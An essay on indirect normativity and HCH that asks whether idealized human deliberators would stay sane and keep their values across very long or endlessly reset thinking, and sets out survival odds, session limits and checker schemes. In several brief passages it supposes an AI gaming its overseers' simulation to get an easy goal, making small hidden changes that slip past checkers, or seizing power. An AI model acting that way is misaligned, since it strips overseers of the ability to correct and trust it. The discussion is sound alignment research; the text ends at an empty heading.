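# Would people stay sane and keep their values under very long or endlessly repeated deliberation?

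## Two ways to idealize a person's thinking

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. This is hard partly because any list of people's values leaves something out, and whoever wrote it would probably want to change it within a year. In indirect normativity, the designers instead describe good conditions for thinking, and the AI's goal becomes whatever a person would conclude under those conditions. *Indirect normativity*, a topic entry on the EA Forum discussion site, gives the usual example, which is what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions.

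People tend to answer a hard question better after a week with the relevant books than on the spot, and afterwards they mostly agree that the later answer was better. Indirect normativity extends that improvement to deliberation that lasts longer than people's lifespans and daily obligations allow.

It may also be unnecessary to carry out the deliberation. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2012) worked out an early version of the approach in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, and readers discussing it in *Formalizing value extrapolation* argued about this point. One thought it superficial to hand a problem to many simulated people when researchers could try to solve it themselves now. The reply was that an AI told to follow the output of an enormous program need only reason about what the program would probably output. An AI that reasons as well as people do could already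 guess, for example, that the simulated thinkers would not endorse torture. Another reader conceded that in practice the AI might have to run the program after all, which would take a prohibitive amount of computing.

The simplest hypothetical deliberation involves one sensible person who has a comfortable place to work, a good library, and as much time as the question needs, even ten thousand years. Their final answer counts as the right one. The other form replaces the one long life with a great many short ones.

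### How HCH works

*Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018; first published in 2016) describes a man called Hugh who owns a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So when Hugh consults it, he is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult a further copy, and so on. Christiano calls this arrangement HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". He offers it as the best precise definition he has of a person's enlightened judgement, but says it has plenty of problems.

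HCH is easiest to picture as a tree. Each node is one copy of Hugh, from when he receives a question to when he returns an answer. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought (a research organization that studied how to split hard tasks among many people), gives a small example in which somebody asks the top node for 351 × 5019. Hugh is bad at long multiplication, so he writes down two smaller questions, 300 × 5019 and 51 × 5019, and sends each to a fresh copy. The first copy asks a copy of his own for 3 × 5019, gets back 15,057, adds two zeros and returns 1,505,700. The second asks for 50 × 5019, gets 250,950, adds 5,019 and returns 255,969. Neither copy knows why his answer is needed. The top node adds the two numbers and answers 1,761,669. This takes five copies of Hugh on three levels, and each does at most one line of arithmetic.

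The same procedure can take on questions that no single copy could settle. Vaniver, commenting on Christiano's post, imagines Hugh facing a mathematical conjecture he cannot prove. Hugh sees that he could prove it with three lemmas, so he sends each one to a copy. The copy who gets the first lemma is stuck too and splits it into three smaller ones. A copy further down recognizes one of these as easy and writes out the proof. Each copy reports a proof, a disproof or a failure to the copy that sent it the lemma. Thousands of copies in different branches may prove the same lemma without learning of one another.

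Another commenter, Richard Kennaway, asked how the recursion ends. It ends when each copy of Hugh answers what he can and passes on only questions smaller than his own. If every copy passes his question on unchanged, the tree grows forever and no question gets answered.

*Implementing our considered judgment*, an essay in which Christiano set out the same idea under another name, states it mathematically. Let J be a function that takes a question Q and immediately gives an answer J(Q). Let R[Q, J] be the answer that the person gives to Q after working on it for a few days, free to call J as often as they like. Then J represents the person's considered judgement if

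J(Q) = R[Q, J] for every question Q.

One more round of thinking, with all the earlier results available, would change none of the answers. Philosophers call such a state reflective equilibrium. For example, suppose the question is whether White can win from a given chess position. The person lists White's moves and looks up J's answer for the position after each one. If those answers are right, the person's answer about the original position is right too. The answer is obvious at checkmate, so the answers are correct there, and then for each earlier position in turn, back to the opening.

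Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists if J can randomize its answers, but it doesn't guarantee that there is only one. Christiano agreed that when questions can lead back to themselves, the definition picks out a class of solutions, some of which may be bad. His example of a bad solution is a "virus", an answer that makes anyone who reads it give the same text as their own answer, whatever the question. He thought anything that extreme was unlikely.

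The essay's definition also holds the person and their surroundings fixed, so the same few days start over for each question. Every copy starts from the snapshot, a stored mental state that includes the person's mood, alertness and thoughts on the day it was taken. A reset ends one copy and starts the next from the snapshot, and only written messages carry over.

### Weak HCH, and the clock

The multiplication example uses weak HCH, in which each copy receives one question, returns one answer and has no further contact with the asker. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), a guide to Christiano's work that Christiano read and broadly endorsed, distinguishes this from a strong version, in which copies can talk to each other directly and share an external memory. Zhu notes that most people mean the weak version when they write "HCH", while Christiano had come to mean the strong one.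 The difference affects how long a copy has to think. In the strong version a copy can receive follow-up questions, and Ought lets the asker send as many as they like. A copy that keeps its memory between questions could in principle have a very long conversation made up of short replies.

Zhu also explains what connects the tree to the solitary thinker. The formalism is an attempt to capture what a person would think about a topic given arbitrarily long, because one copy can make partial progress, write it down and pass it to another who carries on. Ought writes the simplest case as a chain. If H(x, k, notes) stands for a worker who sees the task x, the number k of workers still to come and the notes left by the last one, then three workers in a row give

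H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init"))).

The innermost worker starts from nothing, and the outermost delivers the answer. This divides a long deliberation into segments, with a reset between them. If each worker can question several others, and there is no limit on the number of workers, the result is HCH.

How well this works depends on who the person is and how long each copy gets. Rafael Harth, in a comment on Christiano's post, therefore treats HCH as a family of schemes, written HCHₕ,ₜ, where h is the human and t is the time each copy has to think. Time stops for a copy while it waits for answers from the copies below it, so t counts only its own thinking. Harth doubts that anyone yet knows whether there is a person h whose copies, given an hour each, would produce superintelligent answers.

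The session limit t is the subjective time a node may think before it must answer and cease to exist. A node with a limit of two hours is a two-hour human. Sources differ on the right value. Ought gives its workers 15 minutes, Harth's example is an hour, and *Implementing our considered judgment* allows a few days. Christiano accepts there that both h and t can be too small. A four-year-old with access to their own considered judgement would have nothing useful to contribute on political economy, and an adult who had to answer within seconds might do little better.

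### The ideal and what somebody could build

So far this is an ideal, because it requires exact copies of a living person and a way to pause that person's thinking on demand. Ought writes that "Humans are not functional data structures". A programmer can save a piece of data and repeatedly reopen it at the same point, but nobody can do that with a worker's mind. Ought considered three substitutes for pausing the mind. The first is to pause the worker's timer while sub-questions are being answered. This keeps the same worker on the task, but the worker goes on thinking during the pause, which defeats the time limit. The second is to have the worker write a small program in advance to combine the answers, which avoids the wait but gives the worker no chance to react to them. Ought preferred the third, which is to bring in a new worker after each sub-question with the notes so far, and to accept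 the loss of whatever the first worker had in mind but had not written down.

The other route is to train a model. Christiano defines HCHᴾ, for a prediction algorithm P, as P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. Harth describes this in stages. A first model learns to predict the person's answers, and each later model learns from the stage before it. The full definition is the limit of infinitely many rounds of training, so any real project would have to stop early. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, the program predicts a real person's answer 99 times in 100. The other time, it calls that person in to do the work and learns from the result.

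Different psychological evidence bears on the two versions. In the ideal tree, no node remembers any other session, so every copy starts equally fresh. The relevant questions are how people perform within the session limit, what the snapshot contained, and how someone reacts to learning that they are a copy. A real worker remembers earlier sessions and may start the next one tired. Research on repetitive work and on tiredness that builds up over weeks applies to that worker. It also applies to the model through the training data, because a predictor good enough to imitate a person can also imitate the times when that person works badly.

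Humans are even less directly involved in the training scheme that Zhu describes. The boxes in the tree hold trained assistants, and the final agents need not think like an HCH tree. Human stamina would then matter mainly for supplying the training examples and judging the results.

### How much thinking

Ten thousand years is a round figure for a very long deliberation. At eight hours a day, every day, it comes to 10,000 × 365 × 8 = 29.2 million hours, or 14.6 million two-hour sessions. A career of eight hours a day, 250 days a year, for 40 years is 80,000 hours, so the deliberation would take as many hours as 365 careers.

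If a real person had to do one session in every hundred, as in Christiano's training scheme, that would leave 146,000 sessions, or 292,000 hours, which is between three and four careers. (He expected similar tricks to bring the load down further.)

Some proposals are larger. A commenter on Christiano's post asked what HCH could do if each person had one day and could pass down ten questions, with ten levels in all. A full tree would have about 1.1 billion nodes, or about three million years of thinking in total. Zhu argues that a fairly bright person who knew only arithmetic could eventually prove Fermat's last theorem, and arrives at two billion years of reflection.

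These numbers change which faults are worth worrying about. A lapse that occurs in one two-hour session in a million would occur in about fifteen of the 14.6 million sessions. The solitary thinker instead remembers all the hours, so any effect that a year of solitary thought has on a person could build up over ten thousand years.

### What people fear will go wrong

One reader in *Formalizing value extrapolation* illustrated most of the worries with a single scenario. A kidnapper shuts a man in a box and tells him he must spend the rest of his life there answering one obvious moral question, such as whether to cure Brad of cancer. The man might well become resentful, and mentally ill after the first ten years, and then give the wrong answer out of spite. The reader said a simulated copy of him would feel the same. Christiano replied that the deliberator in his proposal would have unlimited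 computing power and would first make its surroundings pleasant and find some company.

Deliberation can fail in four ways, which can occur separately. Fatigue makes the thinker's answers careless. Boredom can set in even when the thinker is rested, if the question, or the thousandth question like it, no longer interests them and they answer just to be rid of it. In existential disorientation, the thinker dwells on being a copy, being hypothetical, or ceasing to exist once they answer, and loses focus on the question. Value drift is a change in what the thinker cares about that the earlier person would reject even after seeing how it came about.

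The definition includes its last clause because people who think for a long time should change their minds about some things. A change is endorsed if the earlier person would accept it after seeing how it came about. Suppose Anna eats meat without a second thought, and ten years into her deliberation she believes that animal suffering counts as much as human suffering. In one history, she read about pain in fish and repeatedly failed to find a reply to an argument she disliked. Shown the whole record, the younger Anna accepts the change with some discomfort. In the other history, her only companion for those ten years sulked whenever she defended eating meat, and she gave in to keep the peace. The younger Anna would want her old view back. The first change is endorsed and the second is drift, but Anna would give the same answer after either one, so nobody could tell from the answer alone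 which had happened.

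## The view that one person can safely think for thousands of years

Christiano's case for very long deliberation requires a sensible person with very good tools to see the danger to their sanity coming and deal with it in time. It doesn't require someone alone in a bare room to stay sane for ten thousand years. He also had a practical reason for giving the work to a hypothetical thinker. In the post that opens *Formalizing value extrapolation*, he wrote that people facing a possible catastrophe should put their effort into avoiding it and leave the philosophy to someone with more time.

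Christiano wrote in 2012 that he didn't consider his proposal an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. But he thought it was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to something terrible if an AI pursued it without caveats.

### The 2012 proposal

The thinker is a mathematical description of one person's brain, which Christiano calls H. Researchers would record a large amount of neuroimaging data from that person and define H as the simplest model that fits the data. Nobody has to search through the possible models to find H, because a definition only has to specify which model it is.

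Some people thought minds were too fragile to model from recordings, since a small error in the model might produce a deranged person. Christiano thought this fragility would make modeling easier, because a deranged model would soon predict something the real person didn't do and could be ruled out by checking it against the recordings.

Deciding how much of the person to include is harder. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critical essay, uses hunger as an example. Its author is less charitable and thinks less clearly when hungry, which is a reason to leave hunger out, but a thinker who couldn't suffer from hunger might have less sympathy for people who do. One compromise in the essay is a thinker who gets hungry but makes no decisions in that state. The author also thinks best while walking or lying face down on a couch, so the thinker may need a body and places to walk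 and lie down. Over hundreds of years, choices like these could affect the conclusion a good deal.

H works at a computer, T, which has unlimited speed and memory. Christiano explained in *Formalizing value extrapolation* that T could be a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) or an idealized version of the Python programming language. If H starts a program that never finishes, T hangs and the deliberation never produces a verdict, even if H is sane. T could prevent this by stopping any program that would take more than a million years. But Christiano wanted H to be able to run longer computations eventually, so the limit couldn't be permanent.

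At the end H outputs a number, and the AI in the real world tries to make that number as high as possible. The AI never meets H, but it can affect the number because H can use its unlimited computing power to simulate the AI and see what it does. For example, H might output 1 if the AI replaces itself with a safer design and 0 if it doesn't.

One reader worried that the AI would exploit this by behaving in whatever way led H to choose a goal that was easy to satisfy. The answer in the thread was that H should simulate the AI only once the people inside were capable enough to handle it.

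### Comfort and company

Unlike the kidnapped man in the box, H would have pleasant surroundings and company. The company could be copies of H, simulations of other people, or people H found by simulating whole worlds like Earth. One reader pointed out that a decent person might refuse to simulate whole worlds, because some of them would contain terrible suffering.

Readers also thought that comfort could distract H, who might begin with an attractive companion, become absorbed in pleasure, and put off the question indefinitely. They thought building a world from nothing might change H's character as much as an untested psychedelic drug would. Another reader said that H would have to create a whole society, keep it productive, and keep both its members' values and H's own from drifting. The reader thought this was far too hard for one person.

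The start is at least the hardest part of the plan, because H is most alone then and none of the safeguards exist yet. Nobody knows how long this period would last. H would have colleagues almost immediately if T can run copies of H on the first day, but it could take decades if H first has to work out how to simulate a person.

Christiano accepted that H's values could change for other reasons too, for example when H realized that the whole situation was hypothetical.

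### A chain of later selves

By 2021 Christiano had replaced the simulated thinker with people living in the real world. The new version came from work on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to honestly report what it knows.

His main reason was that an AI might be able to seize power without being able to work out what H would conclude. A reader had given an example in 2012 using a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file and practically impossible to turn back into it. Suppose the definition of H contains only a hash of the brain data and an instruction to recover the data by trying every possibility. This is mathematically the same H, but an AI that had only the hash couldn't tell whether H would approve of torture. The reader suspected that the full recordings wouldn't help much either if the AI lacked the computing power to build a working model of a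 person from them.

Christiano also worried, though less, that people in such strange circumstances might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours.

In the new version, each person delegates the verdict to a slightly later self. Suppose Maria has to judge how well an AI has arranged the future. She doesn't know enough today, but she trusts her self of tomorrow to decide, as long as the AI keeps her safe and leaves her alone to think. The next day she passes the decision on in the same way. If each handover covers one day, 10,000 years takes about 3.65 million handovers. Maria has friends, meals and other things to do during that time, and she is free to hand the question to simulated people. Ideally, nothing about her life would suggest that she was one of the people responsible for defining the AI's goal.

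This removes the confinement and most of the loneliness, but our evidence about ordinary lives covers only the first century or so of a ten-thousand-year chain.

This approach may also discourage honesty. The AI reasons about many possible futures and is supposed to reject those in which the people at the end are unhappy with how things turned out. Suppose Maria grows wiser after 3,000 years and sees that something in her past was a mistake. If she reports this, the AI will avoid the history that produced her, and she will never exist. She may prefer to say that everything is fine. Christiano said he didn't think it was clear how to handle this. It is a problem for the whole approach because a person whose values have drifted may be especially keen to keep the new ones.

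### Could the thinkers repair themselves?

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who argues that alignment needs an explicit theory of human values, objected to defining those values as whatever an idealized deliberation would conclude. People can already name ways for the deliberation to fail. Social pressure could become harmful, or the ideal surroundings could change people for the worse in ways nobody has predicted. If we can recognize these outcomes as failures from outside the deliberation, he argued, then its conclusions can't be what we mean by human values.

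One commenter replied that the people inside can describe the failures too, which gives them a reason to work out a theory of what might go wrong, seal off part of the process, and examine it from outside. For example, if they suspect that living only among people who agree with them will make them dogmatic, they could have a hundred copies live that way in a sealed community for fifty years and then compare them with everyone else. If the hundred turn out dogmatic, the others know to live differently. The commenter concluded that the process wouldn't have any failure that people could foresee and could fix by noticing it in a running system.

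Armstrong called this an almost fully general counterargument, because it leaves every problem to wiser versions of ourselves. He had come up with some of the problems himself, and he didn't trust other idealized people to think of them. They might also think of them only after altering themselves. He didn't consider himself special, so he expected other people to find problems he had missed. That was a reason to include a huge number of different people in the deliberation, but a larger group can go wrong socially in more ways.

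The commenter asked why we should be better able to solve these problems now than the deliberators would be later. Armstrong answered that we understand the pressures on us today much better than we understand those on simulated people in the future, and that we agree more strongly with our present values than with whatever theirs might become. He would therefore work on values early and leave technical problems to the simulated selves. Another participant thought less preparation might be enough if the deliberators started with a core set of considerations from which they could work out the rest. Armstrong agreed, though he thought a theory of values was a direct way to get part of that core.

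I find Armstrong's timing objection the most serious here, because the same people have to do the thinking and the inspecting. A group that sets up its sealed experiments in the first year has a reasonable chance of catching a change that would make it dogmatic in year 400. If it waits until year 500, it may look back at the past hundred years of dogmatism and see nothing wrong.

### The odds over ten thousand years

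To see how reliable a thinker would have to be without repairs, let q be the chance that the thinker breaks down irreversibly in any one year, and assume q stays constant. The chance of getting through 10,000 years is then (1 − q)^10,000.

| Yearly risk | Chance of lasting 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
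| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 95,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A person with a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 would probably seem very stable to anyone who knew them, but would have almost no chance of lasting the full period. A 90% chance requires a yearly risk of about 1 in 95,000, which nobody could establish by watching people who live for eighty years.

Assuming a constant yearly risk is a simplification. The real risk might rise as the effects of solitude or odd habits build up, and it might vary a lot between people. Suppose the designers think their chosen person is equally likely to be fragile, with a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, or robust, with a yearly risk of 1 in a million. The chance of success is then about 50%, nearly all of it from the robust case. If they instead used the average of the two yearly risks, they would calculate a 0.7% chance. Success therefore depends heavily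 on choosing a robust person, and the designers would have to choose before seeing how anyone copes beyond the first century.

Backups raise the chance of success much more. Suppose a computer stores a copy of the thinker every year, and outside checkers restore the last healthy copy whenever they find signs of a breakdown. Only the breakdowns they miss are irreversible. If the yearly risk of a breakdown is q and the checkers miss a fraction m of breakdowns, the chance of success over 10,000 years is (1 − qm)^10,000. With a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 and checkers who miss one breakdown in a hundred, backups raise the chance from 0.005% to 90%. There would be about ten breakdowns in the whole period, and the thinker would lose roughly ten years of work. The checkers would also have to change something each time, since an exact simulation restarted in the same circumstances would break down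 in the same way.

The checks don't have to start on the first day. At a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, the thinker has a 95% chance of still being sound after fifty years without them. If the checks start then, the overall chance is about 86%. This seems to me the best version of the case for long deliberation, since the thinker has to stay sane unaided only for about as long as a career.

But the figure of one miss in a hundred assumes that the checkers can recognize a breakdown. If they are copies of the thinker, they will share some of the thinker's blind spots. If 5% of breakdowns are of a kind that every copy would miss, and the checkers catch 99% of the rest, the chance of success over 10,000 years falls from 90% to 55%. Checkers with different backgrounds would help, which is one reason to want Armstrong's larger and more varied group despite its social risks. Checkers can also be too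 strict. If they treat every surprising new belief as a breakdown, they will keep restoring the person who started, and the deliberation won't progress.

Gradual value drift is harder to catch than a breakdown, because there may be no particular year in which anything went wrong. Christiano has sketched a way to measure it for people deliberating in the real world under an AI's protection. Every hour, the scheme measures what percentage of the person's value was lost by replacing them with the person they became. At the end, a much wiser version of the person scores how well things went overall. The AI's total score is the product of the shares kept in each hour and this final score.

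Christiano multiplied the shares so that later good hours couldn't make up for a disaster, as they could if the shares were added. If somebody kills the person and replaces them with a robot accomplice, that hour scores zero, which makes the whole product zero. He saw many problems with this way of combining the scores but thought the direction was promising. One advantage is that the checkers don't need a full theory of what the person wants. They only have to recognize when something has interfered with the person's thinking.

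Another researcher asked whether an AI could make small, hidden changes that built up. Christiano hoped that any interference large enough to corrupt the final judgement would get a score near zero when it happened, as long as the checkers understood everything relevant that the AI did. Keeping 90% of the original value over ten thousand years, or 87.6 million hours, allows an average loss of about one part in 800 million per hour. If checkers looked once a year and missed a 0.1% loss each time, only 0.005% of the original value would remain.

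Comparing each year's thinker with the original person, instead of with last year's copy, would show how far the thinker had moved. But the original would have to follow thousands of years of argument well enough to say whether the change was drift or one they endorsed.

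## The view that copies should think briefly and then be reset

Someone who has been thinking for 3,000 years is hard to compare with the person who began. A session limit makes the comparison easy because every session starts from the same snapshot of that person. If sessions last two hours, no copy is ever more than two hours older than the snapshot. However many sessions the tree contains, no copy lives through a century of solitude or ten years with one sullen companion.

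Two hours is also an ordinary length of time to think, as in an exam or a meeting, so designers can observe how Hugh reasons in his second hour by giving him a question. If he gets through 3,000 sessions without a breakdown, they can be 95% confident that his breakdown rate is below about 1 in 1,000 sessions. (At that rate, the chance of no breakdowns would be 0.999^3,000, or about 5%.) The test would take 6,000 hours, or three working years. No comparable test exists for someone who has to keep thinking for ten thousand years. The real Hugh would remember the earlier sessions and probably grow sick of them, so in that respect the test is harder than the copies' own work. But it wouldn't show how he reacts to being a copy.

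A short limit also helps if the copy of Hugh is slightly inaccurate. It might behave like him for an hour and then gradually stop making sense, and restarting it every hour keeps it close to the state in which it was accurate. One participant in an online discussion of idealized humans said they might stay sane for only an hour from some starting state, but thought they could still be useful in an arrangement that made up for their errors.

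### How short the sessions should be

Proposed limits range from fifteen minutes to two weeks. The table shows how many sessions of each length would add up to ten thousand years of thinking at eight hours a day, counting "a few days" as three.

| Session limit | Where it appears | Sessions in 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Ought | 116.8 million |
| 1 hour | Harth's comment on Christiano's post | 29.2 million |
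| 2 hours | The two-hour human | 14.6 million |
| 1 day | Yudkowsky's exchange with Christiano | 3.65 million |
| A few days | *Implementing our considered judgment* | 1.2 million |
| 2 weeks | A later essay on whether HCH is safe | 261,000 |

*Implementing our considered judgment*, an early proposal, gives the person a few days to think. The person has all the normal tools, including experiments and conversation, which take time. Christiano's definition of HCH mentions no time limit. When a commenter suggested one day per person, Christiano worked with that figure without objecting.

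Eliezer Yudkowsky, an alignment researcher who has criticized Christiano's approach at length, also discussed a one-day limit. In his example, each copy runs for at most a day in total, even if it is stopped and restarted, and then ends. As Yudkowsky understood the plan, copies were limited to a day because a model that imitates people needs many examples of people doing the work, and nobody could collect enough if each example took a month. Collecting 10,000 examples of a 160-hour month would take 1.6 million hours, or twenty careers. At eight hours each, the examples would take one career, and at two hours each, a quarter of one. Yudkowsky wasn't worried here about the sanity of longer-lived copies, and he thought a civilization of long-lived Christianos could do good things.

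Ought chose fifteen minutes because it was interested in how far a task can be split. It even considered giving a worker the whole fifteen minutes to make one change to a page of notes. It also wanted to limit how much of the notes a worker can see, so that there would be a finite number of possible pages and the worker's behavior would be a finite list of responses to them. A computer could then store each response and reuse it whenever the same page came up.

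The need to read earlier copies' notes, on the other hand, favors longer sessions. A reader of the two-week essay suggested that a copy might spend one week learning what earlier copies had found and the next week adding to it. If a session lasts t hours and catching up takes r of them, then W hours of new work take W/(t − r) sessions. If the notes take an hour to read, reading them uses less than 1% of a two-week session and half of a two-hour session, and a copy with only fifteen minutes can't finish them.

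None of these writers argues for two hours, so the figure is only illustrative. They also don't base a limit on evidence about when people start to think badly.

### What a reset erases

A reset erases all tiredness from earlier sessions. But if Hugh slept badly the night before the snapshot, every copy starts short of sleep. The designers can avoid this by taking the snapshot on a morning when he is well rested, and they only have to do this once. Resets also don't prevent a copy from tiring during its own two hours.

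Resetting also keeps boredom from building up, because a copy who receives the thousandth question about fish has never seen the other 999. But if the snapshot were taken after Hugh had spent a week on fish, every copy might start out bored with the subject.

Existential disorientation also ends with the session, but the copy loses any progress it made in getting over it. Suppose Hugh needs twenty minutes to get used to being a copy. A solitary thinker would lose those twenty minutes once in ten thousand years, while two-hour humans would lose them every session, a sixth of all their thinking time. The designers might avoid this by taking the snapshot after Hugh has come to terms with the idea of being a copy.

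Value drift is more complicated because a reset erases good changes of mind along with bad ones. A companion can't wear Anna down about eating meat over ten years if no copy of her lives that long. But when a copy finds a good argument about pain in fish, her new conviction disappears with her at the reset. For that conviction to count, she has to write the argument down for another copy, who is Anna as she was at the start.

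A change of mind therefore survives only if the original Anna reads the case for it and accepts it. This is close to the test for an endorsed change, and it happens at every handover in the tree. The test is imperfect because a written argument can leave out how the writer really came to believe its conclusion, and people sometimes find bad arguments persuasive.

Some changes of mind can't be conveyed in a message. The writer Christopher Hitchens once said that waterboarding was an acceptable interrogation technique. He then accepted an offer to be waterboarded to see if it would change his mind, and it quickly did. He must have known beforehand that it was very unpleasant, so it's hard to say what he could have written to his earlier self that would have had the same effect. "It's much worse than you think" might have worked if the earlier Hitchens had been willing to take his own word for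 it.

Resets also preserve people's instinctive reactions. One participant in the discussion of idealized humans thought long reflection was the dangerous part of human judgement and instincts were the safety check. Suppose a theory of society implies we must kill a whole class of people to bring about a golden age. Someone who has worked on the theory for twenty years may have got used to this conclusion, but a fresh copy would probably still be horrified.

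The reply was that people's instincts come from a narrow range of situations and may be worthless outside it. For example, a player on a very powerful computer might discover that a game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be sentient, and have to decide whether it's wrong to turn the game off. Leaving it on has risks too, since it might use up resources that could do more good elsewhere. A fresh copy has no better reason to trust its instincts about this than a copy that has thought about it for years. The horror at mass killing still seems worth keeping, as long as the copies don't treat every such reaction as final.

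### What messages carry across a reset

Copies can pass moods to each other through what they write. Suppose a copy receives a very sad message, writes sad questions to the copies below it, and gets sad answers back. If each reader passes the mood on nine times in ten, it lasts ten handovers on average, or twenty hours of thinking. If each passes it on 999 times in 1,000, it lasts an average of 1,000 handovers, or a full working year, even though no copy runs for more than two hours.

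The two-week essay argued that the patterns most likely to last are ones people naturally restore after a small change. A sequence of flashing lights that brainwashed the viewer into passing it on would stop working once somebody copied it slightly wrong. But a joke that people can't resist sharing, a conspiracy theory, or a habitual way of framing the problem survives being repeated inaccurately. This makes Christiano's "virus" a less likely danger than ordinary human weaknesses.

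Ought has a partial defense that lets workers handle a text without any one of them reading all of it. Ought hides the text behind a label such as #1. A worker who opens #1 finds only "the question that starts with word #2 and continues with words #3". A worker who opens #2 finds that the word starts with letter #4 and continues with letters #5, and so on. Different workers can open different labels, so the group may be able to analyze a text that would make a person malfunction if they read it whole. This is very slow for all but short messages. The workers also have to tell one another what the pieces mean, and a harmful argument might reappear in their summaries.

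Messages can also carry ordinary mistakes. A breakdown in a node lasts at most until the session ends and leaves one bad answer, whereas a solitary thinker who breaks down in year 400 still has 9,600 years to go. The copy who asked the question may notice a problem and ask again in different words, since an identical copy would give the same answer to the same words. But Ought points out that a bad answer can spoil the overall answer if the workers who use it aren't careful enough.

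The reliability of the final answer depends heavily on how carefully copies check the answers they receive. Suppose a tree has ten levels, each copy asks ten questions and needs all ten answers to be right, and each copy independently makes a serious mistake in 1 session out of 1,000. If askers catch 95% of the bad answers they receive, the top answer is wrong about once in 500 times. If they catch only 80%, it's wrong about half the time. Because each copy relies on ten answers, missing 5% of the bad ones roughly halves the rate of inherited mistakes at each level, while missing 20% roughly doubles it as long as mistakes are still rare.

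Checking uses up some of the two hours. Christiano notes a more general trade-off. The more guarded the person is, the less the system can do, but the more likely it is to reflect the person's interests. He leaves open whether a prudent person can have both.

Ought also considers letting later workers correct an answer after the worker who wrote it has gone. Every page of notes stays open, and the program occasionally shows it to a new worker, who makes a small improvement or leaves it as it is. When a worker changes an answer, the program marks the page of the worker who asked the question as out of date, and someone revises that too. Bad sessions then do less lasting damage, but the program has to keep running sessions after the tree has produced an answer.

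### The people who train the system and the people it serves

Careful, well-rested copies could still produce a harmful result together. Yudkowsky compared the tree to a group of decent people who each carry out one step of a program that none of them understands, so their decency has no effect on what the program does. Christiano agreed that this could happen. His plan is to start with weak assistants that aren't searching for ways to achieve a harmful goal, combine them so that they become more capable without starting such a search, and repeat. He calls the combining step amplification. A two-hour copy of a sensible person seems a good assistant to start with, because it has little time to form a plan of its own and can't remember one after it is reset.

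Christiano also distinguishes the people who train the system's reasoning in amplification from the people who use the system. He usually imagines the trainers as something like Google engineers, while the users are like people who visit Google's website. The system needs trainers because nobody yet understands corrigible reasoning well enough to write it as a program. (A corrigible assistant helps the people it works for stay in control and doesn't resist when they correct it.) Better theory might eventually make the trainers unnecessary, but not the users, because the system exists to help them get what they want.

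He hopes training will make the trainers' failures rarer, but he thinks nobody can remove most human faults. The system therefore has to use people in ways that stay safe despite those faults. For example, fatigue makes Hugh think badly after fourteen hours, so a session limit stops him before then.

Resetting the trainer does not correct his motives. In Christiano's account, the trainer teaches the system to answer questions such as what it should do to be corrigible to Alice, a particular customer. Christiano expects the result to be imperfect because the engineers' motives are imperfect, as they are with other technologies. Some limits on helping Alice are reasonable, such as refusing to tell her how to hack into a bank. But a trainer who quietly puts the company ahead of Alice will do so in every session, because that preference is part of the snapshot he is reset to.

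Nobody resets Alice, so she remembers everything the assistant has done for her. If ten years of getting whatever she asks for make her reckless, she will start to ask for reckless things. Replacing her with a better-trained person would defeat the purpose.

When HCH defines Hugh's enlightened judgement, the copies of Hugh have to reason well and also discover what Hugh himself would want after a very long deliberation. If they reason on behalf of someone else, Alice, they only have to work out how to help her now and keep her able to change her mind. That may take far fewer sessions, and Alice can think about her deepest values in her own time.

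## The view that short limits leave the problem in place

The snapshot contains Hugh's lasting loyalties, but also more temporary things, such as what he read over breakfast and how he has lately tended to approach problems. A reset restores these along with his alertness.

Suppose the designers take Hugh's snapshot on a morning when he is well rested and has just read a long article about the housing shortage. They then ask the top node why so many old people are lonely. Because of the article, Hugh suspects that their children can't afford to live nearby, and eight of his ten sub-questions are about housing. Every copy below him has just read the same article and divides up its own question in much the same way. Their answers agree with each other and with his suspicion, so after a million sessions he concludes that loneliness in old age is mostly a housing problem. None of the copies was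 tired, bored or upset, but if the designers had taken the snapshot the next morning, Hugh might have concluded that the main cause was deafness.

One person working through those million sessions in order would stop thinking about the article within a month or two, but the reset keeps it fresh in mind for the whole deliberation.

The essay that gives each copy two weeks to think makes this argument in general terms. Its author had a gut feeling that the one person in the tree has too much influence for mistakes ever to disappear completely. If a question needs new philosophical ideas and Hugh is stuck in an unproductive frame of mind, every new copy is stuck in it too. Each copy splits up the problem according to Hugh's existing inclinations, then interprets the answers the same way. The author concluded that HCH depends heavily on "philosophical luck", and that people rarely make much philosophical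 progress in two weeks. A human with only two hours has even less time to notice that he is looking at a question the wrong way.

### Looking for arguments that would change Hugh's mind

Hugh could prepare for this danger by telling some copies to look for arguments against his view, and others to try to change their whole outlook and report what they find. The essay's author doubted that this would bring him the truth. An argument from deep in the tree reaches the top only if one copy of Hugh after another chooses to pass it on. Even if no copy means harm, the arguments that arrive are therefore the ones Hugh finds hard to resist, perhaps because of his weaknesses.

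A wide search makes this worse. Suppose the copies examine a million arguments, of which 100 are sound. Hugh always recognizes a sound argument and falls for an unsound one only once in 1,000 times. He will then be persuaded by all 100 sound arguments and about 1,000 unsound ones, so about ten in eleven of the arguments that persuade him are unsound. If he instead examined a small set in which half the arguments were sound, only about one in 1,000 of those that persuaded him would be unsound. Asking other copies to check the arguments that persuaded him wouldn't help much, since they tend to fall for the same unsound ones.

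The author therefore expected a limit on how deep and adventurous such a search could safely be. The author also doubted that copies would settle into one habit of good reasoning that worked for every question.

The essay presents all this as speculation. Its author wondered whether anyone had data on how easily a mood passes along a chain of people, as in a game of telephone. One reader thought the essay was the best explanation so far of what could go wrong with HCH, but considered ordinary incompetence a bigger danger than harmful messages. The reader saw HCH as basically a giant bureaucracy, which people are bad at.

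### Does human research have the same weakness?

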